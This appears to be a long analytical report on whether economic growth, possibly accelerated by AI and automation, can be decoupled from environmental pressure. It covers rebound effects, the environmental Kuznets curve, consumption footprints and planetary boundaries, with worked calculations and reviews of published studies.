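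The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Adding Gillingham and colleagues' ranges for the direct, indirect and price effects gives a total rebound of 30 to 70%, although this probably overstates the total because the effects overlap. The equilibrium models' average of 58% is within that range. A rebound of roughly half seems the best estimate for rich countries today, and nobody has shown that backfire is normal there.

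The critics' case is weaker for AI-driven abundance than for efficiency rules. If AI designs a better motor at almost no cost, the assumption that efficiency is free is close to true. Growth, the channel the critics say nobody can measure, is also the main prediction in forecasts of abundance.

A rebound also has benefits, such as warmer homes or more travel. Gillingham and colleagues note that it lowers overall welfare only if the damage to others outweighs those gains. The rebound in carbon emissions can differ from the rebound in energy use. In one Scandinavian study that Brockway and colleagues review, more efficient homes reduced total energy use but raised carbon emissions, because the homes saved electricity that was already clean while the economy used more energy from dirtier sources.

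### Farmland and water

Higher yields make farmland use more efficient. If yields double, the price of food halves, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.3, farmers need 38% less land. Worldwide demand for staple crops is not very sensitive to price because people can eat only so much, so higher yields should spare land overall.

The opposite can happen in a single region. If its farmers sell on the world market, they can sell much more without lowering the price much, so higher yields make it profitable to clear more forest. Electricity models show the same pattern. Brockway and colleagues report a rebound above 100% for Scotland but only about 30% for the United Kingdom as a whole, largely because Scotland exports so much of its power to England and Wales.

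The best historical test is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s. James Stevenson and colleagues estimated in 2013 that without improved crop varieties, the world would have had 18 to 27 million more hectares of cropland in 2004. That is under 2% of the world's cropland and far less than the revolution's pioneer, Norman Borlaug, had proposed. Thomas Hertel and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the Green Revolution had spared land, but that a similar one in Africa could increase the world's cropland for some decades. Both results come from economic models that compare history with a hypothetical alternative, so they depend on assumed elasticities.

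Water use can rebound too. Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin found in 2014 that Kansas farmers who switched to more efficient irrigation pumped more groundwater, partly because they changed to crops that need more water. Easing pressure on one planetary boundary can also increase it on another. If farmers raise yields by spreading more fertiliser, they may save forest but add to the excess of nitrogen.

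### Saving labour is different from saving energy

Every rebound described so far begins with a saving in the resource itself. A more efficient lamp uses less energy for the same light, but people then use more light, which cancels some of that saving. AI mainly saves labour, which lowers the price of a product without lowering the energy or material in each unit.

If robots halve the price of a chair but each chair still takes the same wood and electricity, then with a price elasticity of −0.3 people buy 23% more chairs, and the energy used to make them rises by the same share. The rebound formula doesn't work in this case because the expected energy saving is zero. The table compares the two kinds of progress.

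| Price elasticity | Energy use when efficiency doubles | Energy use when labour savings halve the price | Cut in energy per unit that would prevent the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −38% | +23% | 19% |
| −0.6 | −24% | +52% | 34% |
| −1.0 | No change | +100% | 50% |
| −1.3 | +23% | +146% | 59% |

Even the weakest response in the table raises energy use when the saving is in labour. If the price fell by 90% instead of half, energy use would double at an elasticity of −0.3 and multiply by 20 at −1.3. Rebounds are usually below 100%, which means that greater energy efficiency still reduces energy use. We can infer little about automation from this, because cheaper labour increases energy use at any elasticity below zero.

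Automation could also change the energy used to make each unit. A robot that replaces a worker needs power, which raises energy use per unit, while better furnace control lowers it. The 19% cut in the table's first row seems possible for many products. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list rebound among the ways AI could magnify environmental harm, but they stress that the size of such effects is uncertain.

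Free labour can halve a good's price only if wages, including those paid earlier in the supply chain, made up at least half of its cost. Legal advice and haircuts could therefore become much cheaper, but fertiliser would still require natural gas or electricity. Early automation might shift spending towards services that do little environmental harm. That benefit would shrink if robots also built the mines and power plants, because energy and materials would then become cheap too.

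Cheap energy, like cheap labour, lowers the price without any gain in efficiency. Gillingham and colleagues report price elasticities of −0.05 to −0.40 for petrol and electricity, so halving the price would raise use by 4 to 32% in the first few years.

When nearly everything becomes cheaper at once, income elasticity is a better guide than price elasticity, which describes what people do when one good gets cheaper relative to others. If all prices halve and people's incomes hold up, nothing has become relatively cheaper, but everyone is twice as rich. With the lighting figures, a doubling of income would raise use by about 23% at the income elasticity of 2000, but about sevenfold at that of 1900.

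### Saturation and the limits of time

Demand for a particular service tends to level off. Lighting, American driving and laundry all fit this pattern. In a field experiment that Gillingham and colleagues describe, households that received more efficient washing machines washed only slightly more clothes. If everyone had enough of everything, the world would need few extra resources, however cheap goods became.

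But demand that has levelled off can rise again. British use of light was fairly flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century and then began to rise again. People who have enough to eat can switch from lentils to beef, which takes many times as much land per calorie. People can also spend what they save on one thing on another, so a household with enough light and heat may fly more often.

Time limits consumption more firmly, since nobody can consume for more than 24 hours a day. Someone who already drives for an hour each day has little reason to drive for ten, even if petrol is free.

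AI could loosen this limit for some activities. In 2018 Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week to simulate owning a self-driving car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because people sent the chauffeur on errands without them. The sample is tiny and a free week encourages experiments, so the 83% figure is not a forecast. Still, travel no longer took up the owners' attention, and sometimes took none of their time, while fuel was no cheaper than before.

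If people worked less, they would also have more time to consume. The effect on energy use would depend on how they spent that time, because an hour of flying uses far more energy than an hour of reading. Air conditioners, heated pools and computer servers can run all day without anyone's attention, so a shortage of time does little to limit their use.

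## Pollution and income compared across countries

In growth theory, pollution can either keep rising with income or peak and then fall. Economists have therefore looked for a peak in pollution data, mostly by comparing countries with different income levels.

### How Grossman and Krueger found the curve

Research comparing pollution and income across countries began with a dispute over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Environmental groups warned that the agreement would speed up Mexico's growth and make the country more polluted. In 1991 Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger tested this with readings from a United Nations network of air monitors in the cities of up to 42 countries. They related the concentration of each pollutant to the country's income per person and its square and cube, adjusting for the monitor's surroundings, the year and how much the country traded.

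Sulphur dioxide and smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000, roughly Mexico's level at the time, as Stern (2015) recounts in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*. In 1995 Grossman and Krueger added measurements from rivers, including oxygen, sewage bacteria and heavy metals, and put most turning points below $8,000. These figures are in 1985 dollars, each equal to about three dollars today.

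Grossman and Krueger expected richer citizens to demand stricter rules, and did not think that higher income would clean the air by itself. The World Bank's 1992 *World Development Report* made the curve famous, but others left out this caveat. The economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote that for most countries the best and probably the only way to a decent environment "is to become rich".

The Bank's own background research was less encouraging. Nemat Shafik examined ten indicators and found that access to clean water and sanitation improved as income rose, and that city air improved once income per person passed $3,000 to $4,000. But river quality got worse, and household waste and CO2 emissions per person kept rising.

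### How to compute a turning point

Most later studies use logarithms:

ln E = a + β₁ ln Y + β₂ (ln Y)²

E is pollution per person and Y is income per person. Researchers usually add a constant for each country, to allow for lasting differences such as climate, and one for each year, to allow for events that affect everyone. The slope of this curve, β₁ + 2β₂ ln Y, is the income elasticity of pollution. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, the elasticity shrinks as income rises. It reaches zero at the turning point:

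Y* = exp(−β₁ ÷ 2β₂)

With illustrative values of β₁ = 4.05 and β₂ = −0.20, pollution peaks at an income of exp(10.125), or about $25,000. A 1% rise in income raises pollution by 0.92% at an income of $2,500 and lowers it by 0.37% at $62,500.

Changing β₂ from −0.20 to −0.18 while holding β₁ fixed raises the peak to $77,000. In practice, errors in the two coefficients partly offset each other, but published estimates still vary this much. For sulphur dioxide emissions, Stern and Michael Common found a turning point of $9,000 among rich countries and one above $100,000 in a sample that included more poor countries.

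A squared term can also be highly significant even when the curve peaks at an income too high to matter in practice. In 2014, Gregory Chow and Jie Li reported "conclusive" evidence of a curve for CO2, with a t-statistic of nearly 23 on the squared term (2 is the usual threshold). Stern points out that their average turning point is $378,000, which is far above the average income in any country.

### Which pressures turn down

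| Pressure | Pattern as income rises | Boundary affected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe water and poor sanitation | Falls from the start | None |
| Smoke and fine particles in city air | Often peaks and falls; the turning point is uncertain | Aerosols |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions | Down steeply in rich countries, though perhaps not because of income | Aerosols |
| CO2 emissions | Rise, then flatten or fall in some rich countries | Climate change, ocean acidification |
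| Nitrogen that crops fail to absorb | Peaks and falls in some rich countries | Biogeochemical flows |
| Forest area | Shrinks, then often recovers | Land-system change |
| Loss of habitat and species | No reliable turning point | Biosphere integrity |
| Water use | Depends on the data and method | Freshwater change |
| Household waste | Rises | Novel entities, in part |
| Material use | Rises, but less than in proportion | Several |

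The curve fits best for harms that people can see or smell near home. The people who pay for cleaner city air also breathe it, so national and city governments have good reason to act. Most of these harms have no planetary boundary. Aerosols are the exception, and their global level is already within the boundary.

Even for air pollution, concentrations in cities start falling earlier in a country's development than national emissions do. Thomas Selden and Daqing Song estimated in 1994 that emissions peak when income per person reaches about $7,000 for carbon monoxide and $13,000 for nitrogen oxides, in 1990 dollars. Factories and people tend to move out of crowded city centres as a country develops, so downtown air can improve while the country emits more.

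For CO2, the newest estimates are more favourable than the older ones. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, a meta-analysis of 588 earlier estimates, found no support for a curve in which greenhouse gas emissions rise and then fall as income grows. *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) found such a curve in data from 191 countries between 1989 and 2022. Its average turning point is about $25,000 in 2015 dollars, which China and India have not reached.

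When Bettarelli and colleagues looked at the 39 advanced economies separately, the curve flattened but did not turn down. This is a serious weakness in the result, because these countries account for most of the incomes above $25,000 and should show the downward half most clearly.

The evidence on nitrogen is somewhat encouraging. In 2015 Xin Zhang and colleagues found that in many countries surplus nitrogen, which crops do not take up, rose with income and later fell. But the control variable for the nitrogen boundary is the total nitrogen that people fix for farming. A country that grows more food from the same amount of fertiliser therefore reduces its surplus without changing the control variable.

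The evidence for an environmental Kuznets curve is weaker for wildlife. Simon Dietz and Neil Adger (2003) found no such curve in the loss of tropical habitat and species, although richer governments did protect more land. For water use, David Katz concluded in 2015 that whether a curve appears depends heavily on the choice of dataset and technique.

### Forests that grow back

Alexander Mather coined the term "forest transition" for the point where a country's forest stops shrinking and starts to expand. France has roughly doubled its forest since the early nineteenth century. Vietnam, Costa Rica and China made the same transition much more recently.

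One explanation for the return of forests is that factories and cities offer better wages, so farmers abandon steep or stony land and trees grow back. Another is that scarce timber gives landowners and governments a reason to plant. Automation could lead farmers to abandon more of this land if robots made good farmland more productive. But hillside farms fail mainly for lack of cheap labour, so robots that supplied it could also keep those farms running.

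Income seems to matter most for forests when countries are poor. In a 2017 study, Jesús Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues used satellite images to compare forest cover on either side of national borders, where soil and climate are similar. Income was strongly related to forest cover among poor countries, but the relationship faded among richer ones. They described this as evidence for half of a Kuznets curve, in which forest loss slows as countries develop but forests do not automatically recover.

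Forest regrowth also helps the land-use boundary more than the biodiversity boundary. A eucalyptus plantation counts towards forest area, but it shelters few of the species that lived in the forest it replaced.

### Curves that appear in random data

According to Bettarelli and colleagues, surveys of about 200 articles found that some 80% support the environmental Kuznets curve. This is weaker support than it sounds, because such a curve can appear in unrelated data. Tom Verbeke and Marc De Clercq generated large numbers of unrelated artificial data series and still found a "Kuznets curve" in 40% of cases.

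Income and emissions are both non-stationary, meaning they drift over time without returning to a fixed average. Two such series can look related by chance, so statisticians test for cointegration, a stable long-run link between them. *The carbon Kuznets curve* (Wagner, 2008) shows that the usual tests fail here because they are not valid for the square of a drifting variable and because they assume that different countries' income and emissions move independently, although an oil shock hits all countries together. Using methods that deal with these problems, Wagner found that CO2 and sulphur emissions simply rise with income.

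Piaggio and Padilla (2012) studied 31 countries from 1950 to 2006 and rejected the hypothesis that the relationship between income and CO2 emissions has the same shape or turning point across countries.

*A Dynamic Nonlinear Panel Decomposition Model for the Global Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Amoroso, García-Martos and Koopman, 2026) offers the most careful reply so far. It replaces the squared term with two S-shaped curves, which represent emissions rising as a country industrialises and falling during a green transition. Both curves have upper and lower limits, which avoids the problem with the squared term. The model also gives each country its own baseline, which can change over time, so France's switch to nuclear power does not count as an effect of income.

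One estimate, based on 15 large economies from 1980 to 2019, is that pollution peaks at an income of about $38,000 in 2021 dollars, with a 95% range of roughly $31,000 to $46,000. When the model includes a separate green transition for Europe, the peak comes at $30,000 in Europe and $44,000 in the other economies. For the emerging economies alone, the estimated peak is just above the incomes they have reached.

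This answers much of the criticism about drifting data, but it is a poor test of whether a peak exists. Because the second S-curve is set to start later than the first, the function always has a peak, and the data can only determine where it is.

### Did rich countries send their pollution abroad?

Rich countries might have become cleaner by closing their dirtiest factories and importing the goods from countries with weaker environmental rules, which economists call pollution havens. If that were the whole explanation, the last countries to grow rich could not become cleaner in the same way, because they would have nowhere left to send their heavy industry.

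Most research finds that moving polluting production abroad played a small role at best in reducing pollution in richer countries. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. Most of the fall came from making the same products more cleanly. Carbon Brief's *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low* (2026) reports that the CO2 emitted to produce Britain's imported goods has stayed roughly constant since about 2008, so imports have not cancelled the fall in domestic emissions since then. They did cancel some of the earlier fall, because the CO2 emitted to produce them was still rising.

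A country can also import a lot of pollution without having driven any factories abroad. If Britain and a coal-dependent country sell each other the same amount of steel, Britain imports more carbon than it exports.

Forests are a partial exception. Patrick Meyfroidt and colleagues examined seven developing countries where forest had recently begun to recover. These countries' growing use of land abroad offset 22% of the regrown area over the whole study period and 52% in its last five years, so about half of the recent recovery was a net gain for the world.

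### What income may stand in for

Rich countries tend to have educated voters, working courts and strict environmental laws. In a regression of pollution on income alone, the estimated effect of income includes their effects too.

*Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us?* (William Moomaw and Gregory Unruh, 1997) examined 16 countries whose CO2 emissions had stopped rising with income. The changes clustered around the oil shocks of the 1970s, even though the countries had very different incomes then. High oil prices and the policies that followed explain this timing better than a universal income level at which emissions stop rising.

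Bettarelli and colleagues tested whether the link between income and CO2 emissions is weaker where carbon pricing is stricter. At the average income in their sample, a 1% rise in income goes with a 1.41% rise in CO2 per person. At the same income, in countries where carbon pricing is stricter by one standard deviation, the rise is 1.07%, so emissions still grow slightly faster than income.

Carbon pricing probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Bettarelli and colleagues class a carbon tax as strict even if it averaged just $6 a tonne over the whole period, which adds about five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. Governments that tax carbon usually also have efficiency standards and subsidies for clean power, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these policies.

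The evidence on democracy is mixed. Torras and Boyce (1998) argued that the distribution of power underlies the link between income and pollution, and they found that literacy and political rights were associated with a cleaner environment, especially in poor countries. Joshi and Beck (2018) found that political freedom made growth more polluting, possibly because it lets industries lobby more easily.

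The curve may still work as a forecasting tool for ordinary development. If income leads to education and education leads to clean-air laws, income still predicts clean air. The forecast is less convincing for AI-driven abundance, because robots could multiply a country's income without educating anyone or giving people who live beside the factories more power over them.

The economy also might not change in the usual order, from farming to industry and then to services. *The rise and fall of fossil fuels*, which fits a model to British data from 1560 to 2001, attributes the rise and fall in emissions per unit of output mainly to that sequence. An industrial explosion would move output back towards factories and power plants.

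Castle and Hendry (2026) argue in *The 'climate Kuznets curve'* that fossil fuels, not income, cause CO2 emissions, and that there would be little relationship between CO2 and income in an all-electric world. They therefore see cutting economic output as a mistaken remedy. This is persuasive for the climate if the electricity is clean, but clean power does much less to reduce nitrogen pollution or habitat loss.

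### Incomes that no country has reached

If AI raised average income to ten times today's estimated turning points, the predicted effect on pollution would depend almost entirely on which equation the researcher chose.

| Equation | CO2 per person after income rises tenfold |
|---|---|
| Squared logarithms, starting from the $25,000 peak in the example above | 65% lower |
| Two S-curves, starting from Amoroso and colleagues' $38,000 peak | 97% lower |
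| Constant elasticity of 0.9, close to Stern's estimates | 7.9 times as high |

The 97% fall results largely from an assumption. Amoroso and colleagues give both S-curves the same height, so emissions must eventually return to the level of a very poor country. The midpoint of their green transition is about $96,000, above every income in their data, so most of the projected decline is at incomes they did not observe.

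A cubed term also allows an N-shaped curve, in which emissions rise again at high incomes. *Beyond the inverted U-shape* (2020) presents evidence of this shape for CO2 across 69 countries. Bettarelli and colleagues tried a cubed term too but found no significant effect. Either way, a few rich countries determine the high-income end of the curve, and several are unusual, such as oil exporters and financial centres.

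Some countries with incomes of $40,000 or more have reduced their CO2 emissions while their economies grew, so high income does not make rising emissions inevitable. But we can't infer from their records how people would behave at incomes of $400,000.

### Getting rich in years

At 2% growth, a country takes 70 years to go from an income of $10,000 to $40,000. At 5% it takes 28 years, and at 30% just over five.

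If emissions depended only on income, a country that grew faster would emit less in total over the same rise in income, because it would spend less time at the middle incomes where emissions are highest. Compared with 2% growth, the total would be about 2.5 times smaller at 5% and 13 times smaller at 30%.

But Stern's estimates suggest that much of the improvement comes with time rather than income. Stern compared countries' long-run growth rates, which avoids some of the problems with data that drift over time, and separated the effect of growth from changes that happen without it. For emissions linked to industry, each 1% of income growth adds 0.85 to 0.9% to emissions per person. In a typical country with no growth, sulphur and industrial greenhouse gas emissions fall by 1 to 1.5% a year as cleaner methods spread and governments tighten rules. For CO2 alone, Stern found no clear decline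 without growth.

With an elasticity of 0.9 and the larger yearly decline of 1.5%, emissions per person fall only if income grows by less than about 1.7% a year. On these estimates, faster income growth means more pollution, with emissions per person rising by 0.3% a year at 2% growth, 2.9% at 5% and 25% at 30%.

AI might also speed up the yearly improvement, and rapid growth would renew the world's equipment. After five years of 30% annual growth, nearly three quarters of all machinery would be less than five years old, assuming it grew in line with output. Clean designs could take over very quickly, but only if they were ready and builders chose them from the start. Otherwise, the world would have a huge new stock of dirty equipment. No large economy has ever sustained growth this fast, so past records are little help in predicting how fast legislatures would respond.

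### A falling flow and a growing stock

Nearly all of these studies measure a country's annual emissions or the concentration of pollutants in its air at the time, but CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere. If a country's CO2 emissions rise steadily from zero for 50 years and then fall steadily back to zero over the next 50, half of the total is emitted after the peak.

Forests show the same gap. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reported in 2025 that net forest loss had slowed from 10.7 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 4.1 million a year over the previous decade. But the control variable for this boundary is the area of forest left, which is still shrinking.

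The pollutants with the most convincing downturns are mostly short-lived ones like sulphur and smoke. Sulphur dioxide washes out of the lower air within days, so cutting emissions clears the air almost immediately, whereas phosphorus in lake sediment can feed algae for decades after farmers use less of it. A government that cleans up short-lived pollutants can expect its own voters to notice before the next election. If it cut CO2, it would pay now for a benefit that arrives slowly and goes mostly to people in other countries.

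## Whether economies have grown while their footprints shrank

When a country imports steel instead of making it, the CO2 is emitted abroad, so the country's territorial emissions can fall while its people use as much steel as ever. *Leveraging International Trade for the Ecological Transition* attributes 19% to 50% of the pressure on planetary boundaries to world trade, depending on the boundary. To test whether economies have grown without adding pressure, researchers therefore use footprints, which count the pressure caused by everything a country consumes, wherever it occurs.

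### How to compute a footprint

The calculation of a carbon footprint starts from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. Suppose carmakers need $20 of imported steel for every $100 of cars, and steelmakers need $20 of steel for every $100 they produce. Buying $100 of cars then requires $20 of steel, another $4 to make that steel, another $0.80 to make the $4, and so on, for a total of $25. If carmaking emits 0.1 kg of CO2 per dollar of output and steelmaking emits 2 kg, the footprint is 10 + 50 = 60 kg. The carmaking country's territorial record includes only the 10 kg, because the steel was made abroad.

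For a whole economy, let y be the list of goods that final buyers purchase, x the total output of each industry, and A the table of inputs per dollar of output. Industries must produce enough for final buyers and for each other, so x = Ax + y. Solving for x gives

footprint = E(I − A)⁻¹y

where E is each industry's pressure per dollar and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The term (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, named after the economist Wassily Leontief. It adds up the whole chain of purchases, as the sum of $20, $4, $0.80 and so on did for steel.

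*Globalized Consumption Undermines Efficiency-driven Sustainability Gains across Planetary Boundaries* (Dobkowitz, Kemfert and colleagues, 2026) uses the EXIOBASE database, which divides the world into 49 countries and regions with 163 industries each, so the matrix A has nearly 8,000 rows. Each industry in each country gets one average figure for its environmental pressure per dollar. If a country's exporters are cleaner than the firms that supply its home market, its foreign customers' footprints come out too high. The tables also record money instead of tonnes, so someone who pays twice as much for a similar chair appears to have used twice as much wood.

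### The world as a whole

Decoupling is relative if pressure grows more slowly than output, and absolute if pressure falls while output grows. Decoupling is sufficient only if pressure falls fast enough to return within a boundary by a stated date. These tests are simplest to apply to the world as a whole, because it has no imports.

World GDP more than doubled between 2000 and 2022 (Fanning and Raworth, 2025, *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*). Over roughly the same period, nitrogen use rose by 44%, phosphorus use by about two thirds, and the plant growth that people take by about 15%. All three grew more slowly than GDP, but none of them fell. Production of hazardous chemicals rose from 933 million to 1,964 million tonnes, only slightly more slowly than GDP, if at all.

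Nine of the ten indicators with data over time got worse, and only the ozone layer held steady. The median overshoot rose from 75% to 96%. Fanning and Raworth calculate that the typical indicator would have to improve nearly twice as fast as it has been getting worse to end overshoot by 2050.

This is strong evidence that growth has not been sufficiently decoupled from environmental pressure so far, but the comparison can understate progress on climate. Two of the ten indicators, the CO2 concentration and the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, can keep rising for years after annual emissions start to fall. Nitrogen is a fairer test because farmers could reduce their use of it within a season.

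### Rich and emerging economies, 2000 to 2020

The 2026 preprint *Decoupling must accelerate threefold to align national environmental footprints with planetary boundaries* separates the causes of change in seven footprints. It treats each footprint as population times GDP per person times pressure per unit of output, with a further term for the share of production that takes place abroad. Each cause gets a number of percentage points:

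contribution = L × ln(new value ÷ old value)

L is a kind of average of the footprint at the start and end of the period. For example, if the footprint averages 90 and population rises by 10%, population growth contributes 90 × ln 1.1 = 8.6 points. With this average, the contributions add up exactly to the total change. The table shows four of the seven footprints, as percentages of their level in 2000.

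| Footprint | Population | Affluence | Trade | Technology | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced economies** | | | | | |
| Climate | +13.5 | +12.9 | +11.4 | −54.1 | −16.3 |
| Nitrogen | +13.8 | +12.8 | +10.6 | −39.9 | −2.7 |
| Land | +12.0 | +12.0 | +14.3 | −63.0 | −24.6 |
| Biodiversity | +12.7 | +12.3 | +13.7 | −55.5 | −16.8 |
| **Emerging and developing economies** | | | | | |
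| Climate | +37.2 | +101.5 | +6.2 | −44.8 | +100.1 |
| Nitrogen | +31.5 | +87.7 | +4.8 | −58.7 | +65.3 |
| Land | +24.3 | +69.4 | +2.8 | −88.6 | +7.9 |
| Biodiversity | +28.2 | +78.7 | +3.5 | −72.2 | +38.1 |

Advanced economies have grown while all four of their footprints shrank, even with imports included, though the nitrogen footprint barely fell. Trade added about as much to their climate footprint as rising incomes did, because these economies bought more from countries with dirtier production.

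Emerging economies are the more useful precedent for AI-driven abundance. Their contributions from population and affluence imply growth of 4.5% to 5% a year, close to the strong-growth case. As they grew at that pace, their climate footprint doubled, while their land footprint hardly grew even though they produced far more food.

"Technology" in this table means whatever population, affluence and trade do not explain. It includes higher crop yields and cleaner power stations, but also changes in what people buy. When a family gets richer and spends a smaller share of its income on food, part of the effect on its footprint appears under technology.

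The sufficient test requires dividing each global limit among countries, and the preprint uses three rules for doing so. The first gives every person an equal share. The second (grandfathering) lets each country keep the share of world pressure it had in 2000. The third gives poorer countries more per person. The table applies these rules to the advanced economies in 2020. A value of 1.0 means exactly at the limit. The last column extends the 2000–2020 pace into the future.

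| Footprint | Equal shares | Grandfathering | Ability to pay | Years to reach an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 4.8 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 180 |
| Nitrogen | 3.2 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 840 |
| Land | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 40 |
| Biodiversity | 6.8 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 210 |

The choice of rule determines whether rich countries are within their limit for land and changes their climate overshoot more than fivefold. It doesn't affect the world totals, which exceed the limit for all four footprints.

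Water is the only footprint that stays within its limit under every rule, at 31% of the limit worldwide, but that limit is an older boundary of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year. The current boundary measures how much land has disturbed river flow or soil moisture, and both measures are past their limits.

### Germany's imports

Germany has strict environmental rules and trades a great deal, so it is a good test of whether imports cancel progress at home. Dobkowitz and colleagues tracked seven types of impact from 1995 to 2022 and compared each with Germany's equal per-person share of a global limit. Germany exceeded its share for six of the seven in every year, with water use again the exception.

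The climate impact of goods that Germans both made and bought fell by 44%, while the impact of their imports rose by 15%. Producers in Germany and abroad became cleaner at similar rates, but Germans bought much more from abroad, where each euro of production does more harm. Part of that difference in harm per euro may only reflect lower prices, since a euro buys more goods abroad.

Dobkowitz and colleagues found that while German consumption grew, its total impact, including imports, fell in four of the seven categories: by 15% for climate, 20% for land, 26% for fossil fuels and 28% for the gases that form smog. These figures don't support their statement that absolute decoupling disappears in every category once imports are included. The decoupling in those four categories was absolute but not sufficient, since the fall in climate impact averages only 0.6% a year.

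They also estimate that if imports had kept their 1995 share of German purchases, the impact would have grown by 13 percentage points less for climate and 97 points less for water. The climate figure is a plausible guide to the effect of trade, but the water figure assumes that German producers could have replaced water-intensive foreign crops such as cotton with their own goods, using as little water as German industry typically does.

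### Falling material use and the choice of period

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for absolute decoupling in a 2019 book. He argued that Americans were using less of most materials each year while their economy grew. US steel use in 2015 was more than 15% below its peak, and copper use about 40% below. Drinks cans had become thinner, and one smartphone had replaced a camera, a radio and paper maps. Materials cost money, so competing firms look for ways to use less of them. McAfee did not extend this argument to pollution, and he thought reducing it required public pressure and responsive governments.

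American figures of this kind count raw metal but leave out the metal inside an imported washing machine, which can reverse the result. *The Elephant in the Room* (2021) notes that Canada, Germany, Italy and Japan had cut their domestic material use while their economies grew. But in 2015, Wiedmann and colleagues included the materials used to produce imports and found that rich countries' material footprints had kept pace with GDP.

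Newer data are more favorable to McAfee. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington (2026), in *Evaluating decoupling Evidence*, examined the material footprints of 105 countries from 1970 to 2022 and found an apparent peak in 25 of them, including Britain, Germany and Japan. Only eight of the 25 passed a stricter check with both of the flexible curves the researchers fitted. Britain, Portugal and South Africa were among the eight, but so was Cuba, where shortages of fuel and imports hold consumption down. In several European countries the fall followed the 2008 financial crisis, when construction slumped.

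Requena-i-Mora and Brockington estimated the income at which Britain's material footprint peaks, using two different periods. With data from 1990 to 2021, the peak comes at about $31,000. With data from 1875 to 2024, it comes at $126 million, which nobody will reach soon. They conclude that the footprint's recent fall is a temporary fluctuation.

The longer series is weak evidence for that conclusion because a century of industrialisation dominates the fitted curve, and only about eight yearly observations cover the period in which a lasting fall could appear. The two researchers also reserve the term "structural decoupling" for countries that have stayed within sustainable limits ever since they industrialised, so Britain would not qualify even if it halved its footprint tomorrow. Their data show that material use has peaked in some rich countries, but it is too early to tell whether it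 will stay below those peaks.

Across all 105 countries, a 1% rise in income goes with a rise of about 0.5% in material use per person. If that relationship held, a tenfold rise in income would roughly triple material use. But tonnes are a crude measure of harm, because a tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of coal.

### Are CO2 emissions falling fast enough?

Carbon footprints have a longer record of absolute decoupling. *More from Less?* (2020), a study of city size, cites a count of 124 countries between 2000 and 2014. The carbon footprint fell while the economy grew in 27 countries, grew more slowly than GDP in 17, and did not decouple from GDP in the other 80.

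Vogel and Hickel (2023) set a stricter test in *Is green growth happening?*. A country had to show a sustained fall in its CO2 footprint from 2013 to 2019 while its economy grew every year. Eleven of 36 high-income countries passed, and their emissions fell by an average of 1.6% a year. If each continued at its recent rate, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

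To judge whether this was enough, Vogel and Hickel took the CO2 that the world could still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C and divided it equally among the world's people. To stay within their shares, the 11 countries needed to cut emissions by 30% a year by 2025. A limit of 1.7°C is easier to meet, but their emissions per unit of GDP would still have had to fall almost four times as fast as before.

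The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal shares, which is a moral one. Vogel and Hickel call it a minimum standard of fairness because it ignores what rich countries emitted in the past. A critic could reply that the target can't be used to tell good climate policies from bad ones, because no country has come near it. The calculation also excludes the possibility of removing more CO2 from the air than people emit, though very cheap energy might make that affordable.

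Growth accounts for little of the shortfall. Britain, the country closest to its target, needed to cut emissions by 16% a year by 2025. With continued growth, emissions per unit of GDP had to fall by 17.4% a year, and they had been falling by 5.3%. Without growth, a 16% fall would have been enough, so halting growth would have closed only 1.4 points of a gap of about 12. Vogel and Hickel, however, favour cutting energy-hungry production in particular rather than GDP as such. Growth would matter much more in an industrial explosion. If the economy grew by 30% a year, the same 16% cut in emissions would require emissions per unit of GDP to fall by 35% a year.

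Supporters of green growth can answer that evidence from 2013 to 2019 is out of date, because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then. The Global Carbon Project, which compiles national emissions, reported in November 2025 that 35 countries had cut their fossil CO2 emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as a decade earlier. The energy think tank Ember found that new solar and wind power covered all the growth in the world's electricity demand in the first half of 2025.

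These are real gains, but the Global Carbon Project counts territorial emissions, and it expected the world total to rise by about 1% in 2025. Progress may also slow once countries have taken the easiest step. Britain's territorial emissions fell by 2.4% in 2025, according to Carbon Brief, but the country closed its last coal power station in 2024 and can't make further cuts by closing more.

### Who does the consuming

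National averages hide large differences between people. *Keeping the global consumption within the planetary boundaries* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combined an input-output model with spending data for up to 201 groups in each of 168 countries. In 2017, the highest-spending 10% of the world's people caused 43% of carbon emissions, 37% of the loss of wildlife and 26% of nitrogen use.

Their share of the overshoot was larger, at 31% to 67% depending on the boundary, and the top fifth's was 51% to 91%. Overshoot is only what people use above an equal per-person allowance. If the allowance is one unit, and one person uses five units and another uses two, the first accounts for 71% of the use but 80% of the overshoot.

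Abundance could let many more people live like the top tenth. If everyone had consumed as much as that group did in 2017, with the same production methods, Tian and colleagues' figures imply that carbon emissions would have been 4.3 times as high, wildlife loss 3.7 times and nitrogen use 2.6 times. Nitrogen use per unit of consumption would then have to fall by 62% to keep total use at its 2017 level, which is already far outside the boundary.

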